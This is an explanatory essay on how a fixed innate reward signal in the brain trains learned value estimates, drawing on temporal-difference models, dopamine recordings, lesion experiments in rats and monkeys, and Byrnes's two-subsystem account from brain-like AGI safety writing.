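# Fixed reward and learned value in the brain: what a protected reward signal does and does not guarantee

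## Innate reward, learned value and the claim at issue

Some events matter to an animal from birth. Sugar on a hungry rat's tongue, or a burn on its paw, triggers a response in the hypothalamus and the brainstem, two regions at the base of the brain. This innate response is the *reward signal*, which is negative for the burn. An animal has to learn about almost everything else it seeks or avoids, such as which sound comes before food, which path leads home or, for humans, what a banknote is good for. The brain stores what it learns as *learned value estimates*, which are predictions of how much reward will follow from a situation, an object or an action. Reward trains these estimates, which then guide most of what the animal does.

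If learning could change the reward signal itself, an animal might come to treat injury as it treats food. Genes can prevent this if they fix the signal so that learning can't alter it. The claim at issue is that this protects only the training signal. The animal's learned estimates of value can still shift for reasons unrelated to reward, be wrong in situations it has never met, or track a reward signal that no longer indicates anything good. The claim assumes that genes do fix the innate circuits, and how far they do is a separate question.

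### The parts of the brain involved

The hypothalamus monitors the body's energy, salt, water and temperature, and adjusts hormones and drives in response. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, runs reflexes such as swallowing and has its own circuits for taste, pain and sudden threats.

The dopamine neurons are in the midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem. Many of them appear to signal a *prediction error*, which is the reward received plus the value now expected, minus the value expected a moment before. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) reports that recent recordings have complicated this account but not overturned it. *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention* (2024) describes the two main routes that the neurons' fibres follow. One runs from the substantia nigra to the upper part of the striatum. The other runs from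 the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens, in the lower striatum, and to the frontal cortex.

The striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex, probably stores learned values in the strength of the connections it receives from the cortex. Dopamine adjusts the strength of these connections. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, seems to supply the *state representation*, the brain's internal account of which situation it is in. *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty* (Gershman, 2017) treats this representation as a transformation of incoming stimuli on which value learning operates. The wider prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, keeps goals in mind and helps work out what leads to what.

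The division of labour between brain regions is looser than such a list suggests. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024) notes that the orbitofrontal cortex, striatum and amygdala all contain neurons that code the value of objects and actions. The reward signal, the only thing the argument holds fixed, is less well understood than the learning it drives. According to *A ventral tegmental area GABAergic projection to the ventral pallidum* (2026), it remains unclear how the brain represents the value a reward has before any conditioning. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) likewise found surprisingly little work on how the brain codes innate rewards, except in songbirds.

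In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) found that AgRP neurons, a group of hypothalamic neurons that promote eating, are both necessary and sufficient for hunger to enlarge the dopamine response to food. Activity in these neurons also reduced the dopamine response to other rewards. They affect dopamine release indirectly, by reducing the inhibition that other cells exert on dopamine neurons, which allows a larger response to food.

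A pellet is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. Mineault and colleagues point out that many innate rewards shrink as the animal collects them, and that water can even become unpleasant to an animal that has drunk enough. The assumption here is that the rule for turning an event and a bodily state into an amount of reward stays fixed, even though the amount changes throughout the day.

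### How one learned value trains another

The standard model of value learning is the temporal-difference rule, which neuroscientists took over from computer science in the 1990s. Gershman gives the usual form of the error:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) then increases by α × error.

Here V(now) is the learned value of the situation the animal is leaving, V(next) is the learned value of the one it is entering, and r is the reward that arrives in between. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α sets how much of the error goes into the new estimate.

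Suppose a rat sees a light (the cue), then hears a tone, then gets food. The food is worth r = 1, α = 0.5, γ = 1, and all values start at 0. On trial 1, the error when the tone follows the cue is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, because the tone has no value yet. When the food arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the tone's value rises to 0.5. On trial 2, the tone already has value when it follows the cue, so the error is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 and the cue's value rises to 0.25. The food had not yet arrived on that trial and r was 0, so this increase came from the tone's learned value, not directly from the food.

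| Trial | Error from cue to tone | Cue's value afterwards | Error from tone to food | Tone's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.6875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |

*Bootstrapping* is training one learned estimate on another instead of on reward itself. It lets an animal learn about the early steps of a long sequence without waiting for the end. Its drawback, according to *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014), is that it substitutes current and possibly incorrect estimates for true values.

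Suppose that, in the same example, something other than reward, such as a drug, raises the tone's value from 0.75 to 2 after trial 2. On trial 3 the cue's value jumps from 0.25 to 1.125, which is more than the food's reward of 1. The food then arrives, r is still 1, and the tone's value falls to 1.5. On trial 4 the cue's value rises again, to 1.3125, even though the tone's value is already falling. The cue's value doesn't start to fall until trial 5.

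The reward signal never changed, and it would eventually bring both values back to 1, but only because the rat keeps going through the sequence to the food. The rule changes a situation's value only when the animal passes through that situation, so a rat that stopped entering the box after trial 3 would keep its inflated value for the cue indefinitely.

### Cached values, inferred values, outcome values and habits

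The numbers in the table are *cached values*, which are estimates learned from past experience and stored, probably in the connections from cortex to striatum. A cached value records how good past outcomes were but not what they were, so a rat cannot tell from a lever's cached value of 0.8 whether the lever gives sugar or grain. This is why Dayan and Berridge call such values "free-floating." Cached values are quick to use but slow to learn. When the world or the animal's body changes, they stay the same until the animal goes through the situation again.

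The brain works out an *inferred value* at the moment of choice from its knowledge of what leads to what. A rat represents something like "this lever gives sugar, and sugar is good", and a change in either half immediately changes the lever's value. Long chains of consequences require a lot of computation because they branch into many possibilities.

Inference of this kind has to end with an *outcome value*, which is how good the animal takes the sugar to be when it decides whether to work for it. This value often seems to be learned too, rather than taken directly from the reward signal, and to change only when the animal eats the food in its new bodily state.

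Experimenters separate these possibilities by *devaluation*. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food less desirable by feeding the rat until it is full or by pairing the food with illness. They then return the lever but supply no food, so that the rat cannot learn anything new from the results of pressing. If the rat presses less, it must be using what it knows about the outcome, but if it presses as before, the pressing is a *habit*, an action that the situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value.

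The test may lead an experimenter to record a habit when the rat is still predicting an outcome, if only a general one. Dayan and Berridge suggest that long training may blur the prediction, so that the rat comes to expect "tasty food" rather than this particular pellet. Devaluing the pellet would then leave the expectation unchanged, and the rat would keep pressing.

Both kinds of estimate can exist in one brain and disagree. Dayan and Berridge discuss a proposal that the brain weights each estimate by its uncertainty, which would favour inference early in training and cached values later. They also raise the possibility that inferred values train cached ones, during behaviour or offline in quiet rest and sleep. If offline training happens, a cached value can change while the animal rests and receives no reward.

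A cue with learned value can also serve as a reward. Rats will learn a new response just to produce a cue that previously accompanied food. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) cites an experiment by Pears and colleagues in which rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex failed to learn a response for such a cue but still learned one for an innate reward. So the two kinds of reinforcement depend at least partly on different brain tissue.

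### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives the clearest statement of a separation between fixed reward and learned value. In *Two subsystems* (2022, revised January 2026), the third post of his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem.

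They differ in whether they "learn from scratch". The preceding post, *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2022, revised January 2026), defines a part that learns from scratch as one that starts out producing signals that help the animal no more often than chance, and becomes useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. The genes do not supply the content of such a part, but it is not a blank slate, because they do supply its learning rules, large-scale wiring and learning rates.

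The Steering Subsystem sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes considers this the main reason that similar learning machinery produces a squirrel that buries nuts and a human who seeks status. He also argues that the Steering Subsystem must have its own senses. A mouse's visual cortex may well learn to represent a dark shape expanding overhead, but the genome has no information about which neurons will do so and therefore cannot wire them to an escape response. The mouse needs a second, innate visual system, which it has in the superior colliculus of the brainstem. The same reasoning implies that the innate circuits have no direct access to learned concepts such as debt or popularity.

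Neuroscientists dispute several parts of this picture. The most familiar dispute is over whether the cortex contains innate specialised modules, as evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold. One commenter on Byrnes's post on learning from scratch objected that neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to lines of particular orientations even in animals whose eyelids experimenters had kept shut since before they could see. Byrnes allows for learning before birth, perhaps from waves of spontaneous activity in the retina, and he cites a 2023 review in which Blumberg and Adolph argue that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements in newborns. He is unsure how mainstream his view is. This dispute matters little to the claim about reward, because a cortex that started with some structure would still learn values, and those values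 could still go wrong.

The boundary is also uncertain. In July 2024, Byrnes took the thalamus and the pallidum (a structure next to the striatum) out of the learning part and lowered his estimate of that part's share of the brain from 96% to "more than 90%".

The steering part of the brain does change with experience. Byrnes lists a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes an animal more aggressive the more fights it has won, and another in the rat that raises the baseline appetite for salt after repeated salt shortage. He regards each as a single adjustable setting, closer to a counter than to a learning system. An essay on his work in the magazine Asterisk similarly says that the innate regions have some plasticity, but far less than the cortex, and adds that the details of the theory are far from validated.

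Birdsong is the hardest case for a clean division between innate reward and learned value. A young songbird memorises the song of an adult tutor, and when it practises, its dopamine neurons fire more if a note comes out better than expected and less if it comes out worse. Mineault and colleagues describe how cortical areas that learned the tutor's song compute this evaluation and pass it on, so the teaching signal depends on a memory. The division can be kept if "reward signal" refers only to the innate response and the bird's judgement of its own song counts as a learned value. But then much of the brain's training comes from learned values, perhaps including human taste and the appeal of money, which train further learned values. The innate signal is several steps removed from this training.

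### What a fixed reward signal leaves open

In the notation of the temporal-difference rule the claim is short. A fixed r does not fix V, and behaviour follows V.

The second half holds because reward comes too late to guide the choice. A rat at a fork in a maze has not yet tasted what lies down either arm, so it must choose by an estimate, either cached or inferred. If the estimate is wrong, the rat will take the wrong arm, however accurately it responds to the food once it gets there.

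The first half needs a qualification, because under favourable conditions a fixed r eventually determines V. The temporal-difference rule brings values into line with the reward that actually follows if the environment does not change, the animal keeps visiting the relevant situations, and its state representation distinguishes situations that differ in reward. These conditions are hard to meet outside a laboratory, and none of them is a property of the reward signal.

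V can become wrong through *drift*, a change in learned values that no change in reward accounts for. The tone's jump in value to 2 is an example, and bootstrapping spread the error to the cue whose value was learned from the tone's. Whether drift lasts depends on whether the animal returns to the situation and collects the reward that would correct it.

In *misgeneralization*, a learned value or goal fits past reward but gives the wrong answer in a new situation, even though nothing has disturbed the values. A common version of the temporal-difference model, which Gershman sets out, computes V as a weighted sum of the features present. Suppose a rat always gets a light and a buzzer together before food worth 1. If both weights start at 0 and α = 0.5, one trial raises each weight to 0.5. The weights now sum to 1, so the prediction is perfect and learning stops. If only the light signalled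 food, the correct weights were 1 and 0, but the rat has no evidence of that, because any two weights that add up to 1 fit its experience equally well. When the buzzer first sounds alone, the rat will expect half a reward and get none. A more accurate reward signal would not have helped, because the signal was right on every trial.

The remaining failure is *gaming the reward*, which means obtaining the reward signal without the benefit it normally indicates. For example, a calorie-free sweetener triggers the reward for sweet taste without providing energy. Mineault and colleagues mention a milder case, in which the reward from food never quite saturates because the body can store fat. Some researchers blame the obesity epidemic on this together with the abundance of very palatable food. In gaming, V may predict r very well, but r no longer matches what is good for the animal, so the better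 the animal learns, the more effectively it pursues the wrong thing. Preventing learning from altering the reward circuit does not control which outside inputs reach that circuit.

### Innate circuits at the moment of choice

A serious alternative to the claim that behaviour follows V is that the innate circuits both train the learner and act directly on the animal's choices. They could then correct a bad estimate before it does any harm.

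In its simplest form this is plainly true. Byrnes himself stresses that the Steering Subsystem can act without the Learning Subsystem, as when a mouse runs from a shape overhead. He thinks evolution favours this arrangement where an animal needs the behaviour from birth or where a single mistake would kill it. Hunger is a subtler case. Bacharach and colleagues found that hungry animals went on to eat only if dopamine signalling occurred when they encountered food. An innate state of need was thus shaping a signal that the next bout of eating depended on, not only adding to learned values for later use.

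Dayan and Berridge go further and argue that the body's present state enters into the computation of a cue's value at the moment the animal meets the cue, and that it can turn a learned aversion into attraction without new learning. Their main evidence comes from rats that had only ever found the taste of salt disgusting, but approached a cue for it as soon as their bodies were short of salt. If value works this way in general, V alone does not determine behaviour, and fixed innate circuits guarantee more than the claim allows.

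How far innate circuits can correct learned values depends on what those circuits can recognise. A rat's hypothalamus can detect a lack of salt, but this can change the rat's response to a lever only if the rat has learned to connect the lever with salt. If it had learned the wrong connection, its innate appetite would drive it to the wrong lever. The brainstem also has its own detectors for the taste of salt. If Byrnes is right that innate circuits cannot read learned concepts directly, there is no such detector for a bank balance or a reputation, and any innate correction of those values would have to work through predictions that the animal has learned.

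## Dopamine neurons after damage to the orbitofrontal cortex

Reward is only one of the three terms in the prediction error. The other two are learned values, so the signal that trains an animal's values depends on values the animal already has. If those values are wrong, the prediction error will be wrong too, even in an animal whose innate response to food is normal. The most direct evidence comes from rats with damage to one side of the orbitofrontal cortex, but an experiment on healthy monkeys shows more simply how much the learned terms matter.

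### Blocking

In *blocking*, an animal that already expects a reward learns little about a new cue that appears just before the reward. Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001), in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, trained monkeys with two pictures. Juice always followed picture A and never followed picture B. They then added picture X to A and picture Y to B, and gave juice equally often after both pairs. When they later showed X and Y each alone, without juice, the monkeys licked for a median of 323 milliseconds in the two seconds after Y appeared, compared with zero after X. The monkeys had looked at X as they had at the other pictures, so they had not missed it.

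The dopamine neurons showed the same difference. Of the 85 tested, 39 responded to Y but not to X, 16 responded to both, 30 responded to neither, and none responded to X alone. Their responses to the juice suggest why. Early in training on the pairs, 19 of 38 neurons fired significantly more when juice followed B and Y, where the monkeys had no reason to expect it, but only 9 did so when the same juice followed A and X.

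After the first stage of training, A has a value of 1 and the juice is worth r = 1. Nothing of value follows the juice, so the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. X's value changes by α × 0 = 0, however often X appears with juice. B has a value of 0, so the first juice after B and Y gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. With α = 0.5, Y's value rises to 0.5.

Now suppose that A's value is too low. Juice still always follows A and r is still 1, but V is 0.4. The error is 1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6, which raises the values of A and X by 0.3 each. A is now at 0.7 and X at 0.3, which add up to 1, so learning stops, as it did with the light and the buzzer. X would have gained no value if A's value had been right, and more trials with the pair cannot remove what it gained. If A's value is instead too high, at 1.6, the error is −0.6 and X ends up at −0.3, although juice has followed it every time.

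This arithmetic is for natural rewards such as juice. Cocaine, which acts on the dopamine system itself, need not obey it.

### How learned estimates reach dopamine neurons

Any such subtraction requires the brain's learned estimates to reach the midbrain. *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a set of routes. In this model, the amygdala drives the burst of dopamine that follows a cue for reward. The ventral (lower) striatum inhibits dopamine neurons directly, which cancels their response to an expected reward. It also acts through the lateral habenula, a small structure near the centre of the brain, to make the neurons pause if the reward does not arrive. The orbitofrontal cortex holds an expectation of the particular reward until it comes, and the ventral striatum relies on this to learn when the reward is due.

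Recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex also suggest that it contributes to the reward prediction and that other cells compute the prediction error. In *Orbitofrontal neurons signal reward predictions, not reward prediction errors*, Stalnaker, Liu and colleagues (2018) recorded 831 neurons there in rats while changing the number or flavour of drops of milk without warning. The 347 neurons that responded to reward began firing before each drop, and as a group they fired no more when an extra drop was unexpected than when the rat had come to expect it. Dopamine neurons in the same task began firing about 100 milliseconds after each drop and fired more for unexpected drops.

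The two regions do communicate. In 2011, the laboratory of Geoffrey Schoenbaum, a neuroscientist who also worked on these recordings, stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex of anaesthetised rats. Of 15 probable dopamine neurons, 11 fired less during and just after the stimulation. Orbitofrontal neurons excite the cells they contact, so some relay between the regions must turn excitation into inhibition. The ventral striatum and the lateral habenula are candidates.

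### Recording on the damaged side

In the laboratory's main experiment that year, researchers injected a toxin into the orbitofrontal cortex of seven rats, on one side only, and destroyed about a third of the target area. Six other rats had sham surgery. The researchers then recorded from dopamine neurons on the operated side while the rats worked for sugar water.

On each trial, a rat put its nose into a port and smelled one of three odours. One odour meant that only the left well would give a reward, another that only the right well would, and the third that the rat could choose. In the first block of trials, one well delivered the reward after half a second and the other after one to seven seconds. In the second block, the wells swapped delays. In the third, the delays were equal but one well gave an extra drop, and in the fourth, the other well gave the extra drop. The rats got no signal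 that a block had changed, so each new block began with rewards that were better or worse than they expected.

The analysis focused on dopamine neurons that responded to reward, 30 in the sham-operated rats and 50 in the lesioned ones. In the sham-operated rats, these neurons fired strongly when an unexpected reward arrived and slowed down when an expected one did not. Both effects were largest on the first trial of a block and faded as the rat learned. In the lesioned rats, the response to unexpected reward was weaker from the start and barely changed over the block. None of the 50 neurons significantly reduced its firing when an expected reward did not arrive.

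Dopamine neurons in the lesioned rats also responded differently before the reward. When the odour dictated the well, they still fired more for the better well, but the difference was smaller than in the sham-operated rats. When the rat was free to choose, neurons fired more if it was about to pick the better well, but only in the sham-operated rats.

The signal from the sugar water evidently still reached the dopamine neurons. A similar proportion of them responded to it in both groups, and their resting activity was normal. The researchers did not record from the innate taste and hunger circuits, but the lesion was far from them. The damage had altered the learned part of the calculation.

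The lesioned rats still chose the better well as often as the others did, and were as fast and as accurate. The researchers had damaged only one hemisphere so that the healthy side could guide behaviour, and a difference in firing could not simply reflect a difference in what the rats did. The experiment therefore cannot show what the distorted signal would have done to the rats' choices. Evidence for that link has to come from other work, such as the experiments that Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cite in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, in which brief changes in dopamine firing were both necessary and sufficient for learning to predict particular rewards.

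### A missing state

The researchers had expected to find that the orbitofrontal cortex supplies dopamine neurons with the value of the coming reward. To test this, they built a temporal-difference model of the task and removed the values. The simulated response to reward then stayed the same throughout a block, much as it did in the lesioned rats. But it started at full size, because the model had no expected value to subtract from the reward, whereas the rats' response was weak from the first trial. The model also stopped responding differently to the two odours that each signalled which well to use, while the lesioned rats partly kept this difference.

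Removing only some of the values from the model did not fit the data any better. The remaining part of the model kept learning from its errors until its values were correct, so its responses to reward faded normally. The researchers also considered that the lesion might have worked in some rats and failed in others. In that case, some individual neurons should have responded normally, and none did.

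The version of the model that fitted the data left value learning intact but removed information about which well the rat had chosen. The wells look alike, and on free-choice trials the odour is the same whichever well the rat chooses, so it can tell which well it is at only by keeping track of its own choice.

A simplified example shows why this produces weak errors that do not fade. Suppose the left well pays 2, the right well pays 1, and the rat visits them equally often. A healthy learner settles on values of 2 and 1. When the wells swap, the left gives an error of 1 − 2 = −1 and the right an error of 2 − 1 = +1, and both shrink to 0 as the values change. A learner that cannot tell the wells apart has a single value for being at a well, and it settles near 1.5. The better well always gives 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 and the worse one 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Swapping the wells makes no difference to these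 errors, and they never shrink. (The rats' neurons did not show even the small dip that this example predicts for the worse well.)

In the researchers' simulation, no learning rate or amount of training gave the two choices their proper values. The reward was accurate on every trial, but the state representation did not separate the wells, so each reward updated a single value that averaged two situations.

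The experiment shows that the teaching signal depends on what the rat has learned about its situation, but not how often that learning is wrong in an undamaged brain. A lesion is a crude intervention, and healthy rats have no trouble remembering which way they turned.

### Damage to the ventral striatum and the hippocampus

If the orbitofrontal cortex supplies the state, the values might come from the ventral striatum. Takahashi, Langdon and colleagues (2016) tested this with the same task in *Temporal Specificity of Reward Prediction Errors Signaled by Putative Dopamine Neurons*, using seven rats with one-sided lesions of the ventral striatum and nine with sham surgery. The lesions had a more selective effect than this idea predicts. Dopamine neurons on the damaged side still responded to an extra drop and paused when a drop was missing, but they signaled no prediction error when a reward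 came earlier or later than usual. An animal with only a vague idea of when to expect a reward has no basis for treating it as early, and the researchers could reproduce the result by removing only their model's ability to learn precise delays.

This counts against the view that the ventral striatum holds every value that dopamine neurons subtract. The striatum as a whole might still hold them, because the lesions destroyed on average 57% of the target area and did not target the upper striatum, which may also hold values.

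Damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, had a different effect. Zhang, Takahashi and colleagues (2024), in *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, found that damage on one side almost abolished prediction errors at the time of reward, whether the number of drops or their timing had changed. Responses to the odours stayed largely normal. This combination is odd for a simple temporal-difference model, in which the odours get their values from errors at the reward.

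Zhang and colleagues explain this result by the rats' long training. The same kinds of block had recurred many times, so a rat could learn to treat each block as a familiar context with its own values. A rat that is confident about the current block will register an extra drop as an error, but a rat that is unsure can take it as a sign that a block where two drops are normal has begun. The error then disappears because the rat's state estimate has changed, and the odours take on the new block's values. A simpler model without blocks predicted a strong response when a second drop first appeared in a session, but the lesioned rats did not show one.

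| Damaged region | Errors about number of drops | Errors about timing | Errors about flavour | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal cortex | Weak, no pause for missing reward | Weak, no pause for missing reward | Firing stays high | Which well the rat has chosen |
| Ventral striatum | Present | Absent | No data | When reward is due |
| Hippocampus | Absent | Absent | Firing stays low | Which block it is |

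The flavour results come from Takahashi and Zhang's 2024 experiment, in which chocolate milk replaced vanilla milk or vice versa. Rats like the two equally, so r should not change. But in healthy rats, dopamine neurons fired more for the new flavour for a few trials. In rats with hippocampal damage, these neurons never reacted to the switch. In rats with orbitofrontal damage, they fired as much late in a block as they did in healthy rats just after a switch, as though the rats never came to expect the new flavour.

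In this task, orbitofrontal damage had less effect on errors about amount. Dopamine neurons responded less than normal to an extra drop, and this response faded with learning, but they again failed to pause when a drop was missing. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the region matters more for predicting what a reward will be than how much it will be worth, and that other areas, perhaps the striatum, can supply much of the value. The response's failure to fade in the 2011 experiment may therefore depend on details of that experiment.

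Errors about flavour also don't fit the standard formula, which represents reward as a single number and leaves out features such as flavour. They suggest that dopamine trains predictions about the features of events as well as their value. Several other findings suggest that the signal carries more than a single error. Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area*, argue that the predictions behind the signal run in several parallel threads instead of one sequence of moments. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) reports errors with different time horizons in different parts of the striatum, so one reward can produce different errors in different places. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* (2016) reports that the errors also reflect inferred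 values, even for cues that rats learned about with no reward present.

### The dispute over what dopamine signals

All of this assumes that dopamine signals some kind of prediction error. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that it does not, at least in the temporal-difference sense. They propose that an animal that receives a reward looks back for cues that came before it more often than expected by chance. The animal then converts this backward association into a forward prediction using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability. In this account, dopamine signals whether an event's causes are worth learning.

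Forward and backward associations usually occur together, but one can be stronger than the other. Suppose a tone sounds ten times and a food pellet follows each time, while ten more pellets arrive with no tone. The forward probability, that food follows a tone, is 1, while the backward probability, that a tone preceded a given pellet, is only one half.

Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice in eleven tests. In one, mice with no experience of laboratory tasks received sugar water at random times, every 12 seconds on average. A prediction error should be greatest for the first few drops and then shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar water in that place. The dopamine response grew instead, even though the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop.

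Another experiment tested bootstrapping directly. Mice received a first cue, then a second cue, then sugar water. Dopamine responses to the two cues rose together early in training, whereas under the temporal-difference rule the second cue should gain value first and then pass it back to the first. When the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward, every mouse still learned the task and the first cue still came to trigger dopamine, although the researchers' temporal-difference model had predicted no learning.

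Blocking cannot distinguish the temporal-difference model from the retrospective model, because both reproduce it. Jeong and colleagues concede that a different assumption about states might reconcile the temporal-difference model with the data, but they object that a theory cannot be proved wrong if its proponents can assume any states they like.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) replied in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* with an experiment for which the two accounts predict different results. Mice learned that water followed an odour 75% of the time. One group then began to receive extra water between these trials without warning. A second group received the same amount of extra water, but always after a different odour. Licking after the original odour fell in the first group but not in the second. The dopamine response to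 the original odour fell in both groups, but by much less in the second.

The original odour came before the same share of rewards in both groups, so the retrospective model predicts nearly the same response in both. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of its settings, and none reproduced the difference, but a temporal-difference model did. In that model, the response to an odour is the odour's value minus the value of waiting just before it. If the odour has a value of 0.75 and waiting has a value of 0.1, the response is 0.65. If unannounced water raises the value of waiting to 0.35, the response drops to 0.4, although the odour still predicts what it did before. Water announced by an odour raises the value of waiting less, because the mouse must still wait for the odour and then for the water.

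However, the temporal-difference model needed the right states to succeed. A common version that represents only the time between odour and water failed completely. In the best version, the mouse became more confident as it waited that the next trial was about to start. Qian and colleagues had designed those states by hand, which is what Jeong and colleagues object to. Qian's team partly met the objection by training small neural networks using only odours, rewards and the temporal-difference error. The networks developed similar states and matched the recordings.

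This is strong evidence against the retrospective model as published, but several earlier findings still need explaining, including the growing response to sugar water and the mice that learned while their dopamine neurons were silent. Garr, Cheng, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, reported further results in favour of the retrospective model, but Qian and colleagues show that their own models can reproduce these too. A third proposal, in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (2024), ties dopamine to how much an event reveals about the rate of reward. Its evidence includes sharp changes in dopamine when a tone that meant "no reward available" started and stopped. A temporal-difference model would also predict those changes, since the value of the situation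 falls when the tone begins and recovers when it ends. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, linked the gradual rise in dopamine that sometimes precedes a reward to the spacing of trials, a result that any of these theories will have to explain.

### Conclusions that hold on either account

The claim about reward depends on much less than the whole temporal-difference theory. On both accounts, the dopamine response to a reward or a cue depends on what the animal has already learned, whether that is a forward prediction or a backward association combined with a typical rate of reward, so keeping the innate response to food constant does not keep this signal constant. The lesion results hold on either account because they are measurements of firing. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex is a source of the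 backward associations that dopamine neurons receive.

Their explanation is less certain, because the idea that orbitofrontal damage merges two states comes from a temporal-difference model. The half-sized errors in the example above are only an illustration. Bootstrapping is also uncertain. If mice can learn about an early cue while dopamine is suppressed at the later one, a wrong value may not pass backwards along a sequence as neatly as the formula implies.

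The accounts also differ on how experience corrects a mistake. Under the temporal-difference rule, a cue loses its value when it repeatedly appears without a reward. Under the retrospective account, the backward association changes only when a reward arrives, so it stays intact when rewards stop. Jeong and colleagues found that after they stopped giving mice sugar water, the mice soon stopped licking in response to the cue, but the cue kept triggering dopamine well after that.

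## Cues that gain value without any reward

If bootstrapping works as the temporal-difference rule describes, a cue can gain value even when no reward follows it. Psychologists have two ways to make a rat look for food after a cue that has never been followed by food. The two methods use the same cues in different orders, and they depend on different kinds of learning.

### Two orders of training

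In *second-order conditioning*, a rat first learns that cue B, such as a tone, comes before food. The experimenter then presents a new cue, A, just before B and gives no food. After a few such pairings, the rat looks for food when A appears.

In *sensory preconditioning*, the experimenter first pairs A with B, before either cue means anything to the rat. The experimenter then gives food after B, and finally presents A by itself. The rat goes to the food cup, although A was never followed by food or by anything that had value at the time.

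The temporal-difference rule explains second-order conditioning. Suppose B has a value of 1 after training, A has a value of 0, α = 0.5 and γ = 1. On the first trial without food, the error when B follows A is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so A's value rises to 0.5. When no food follows B, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, so B's value falls to 0.5.

| Trial without food | A's value afterwards | B's value afterwards |
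|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

A gains value even though no food arrives and the innate response to food stays the same. Further trials remove this value, but A's value stays above B's for a while because it is updated from a value of B that is already out of date.

The same rule gives a preconditioned cue, A, no value. When A and B first occur together, both are worth 0, so the prediction error is 0. When B later gains value from food, A is absent. Langdon, Sharpe and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based predictions for dopamine*, point out that the standard algorithm cannot pass value back to A at that stage. A rat that looks for food after A is probably combining two memories, that A leads to B and that B leads to food. Sensory preconditioning therefore tests whether the rat can infer a value it has never stored, whereas second-order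 conditioning can test whether one learned value trains another.

Mediated learning is another possible explanation of preconditioning. During the training with food, B might remind the rat of A, and A might acquire its own cached value even though it is absent.

### Switching off the orbitofrontal cortex

Jones, Esber and colleagues (2012), in *Orbitofrontal cortex supports behavior and learning using inferred but not cached values*, inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex of rats during the final test of sensory preconditioning. *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference* recounts that cue A no longer made the rats look for food more, but they responded normally to cue B. Jones and colleagues also found that the region was necessary for learning that relied on an inferred value, but not for learning where a cached value was enough.

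The timing of the inactivation counts against mediated learning. If A had gained a cached value while B was being paired with food, the rats should have been able to use it in the test, as they used B's. Langdon and colleagues conclude that the brain works out A's value during the test itself.

A different method gave the same result. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, gave rats a drug that silences the orbitofrontal cortex only if it carries an artificial receptor. The six rats without the receptor responded more to A than to a control cue, but the eight with it did not. The region also seems to matter earlier, when rats first experience the neutral pairs. Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, found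 that silencing it at that stage prevented the later inference. Rats also responded less to a preconditioned cue after the food was devalued, as they should if they expect that particular food.

### Dopamine responses to a preconditioned cue

If dopamine neurons had access only to cached values, they should respond to a preconditioned cue as they do to any other cue that never preceded food. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* (Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum, 2016) reports a test of this prediction in 14 rats. The rats were first trained with two neutral pairs, A then B and C then D. Food later followed B but not D. In the final test, 52 probable dopamine neurons responded to all four cues, perhaps because the rats had not met some of them for days, but fired more for A than for C. Novelty cannot explain this difference, because the rats had the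 same amount of experience with A and C. Neurons that distinguished strongly between B and D also tended to distinguish strongly between A and C (correlation 0.63).

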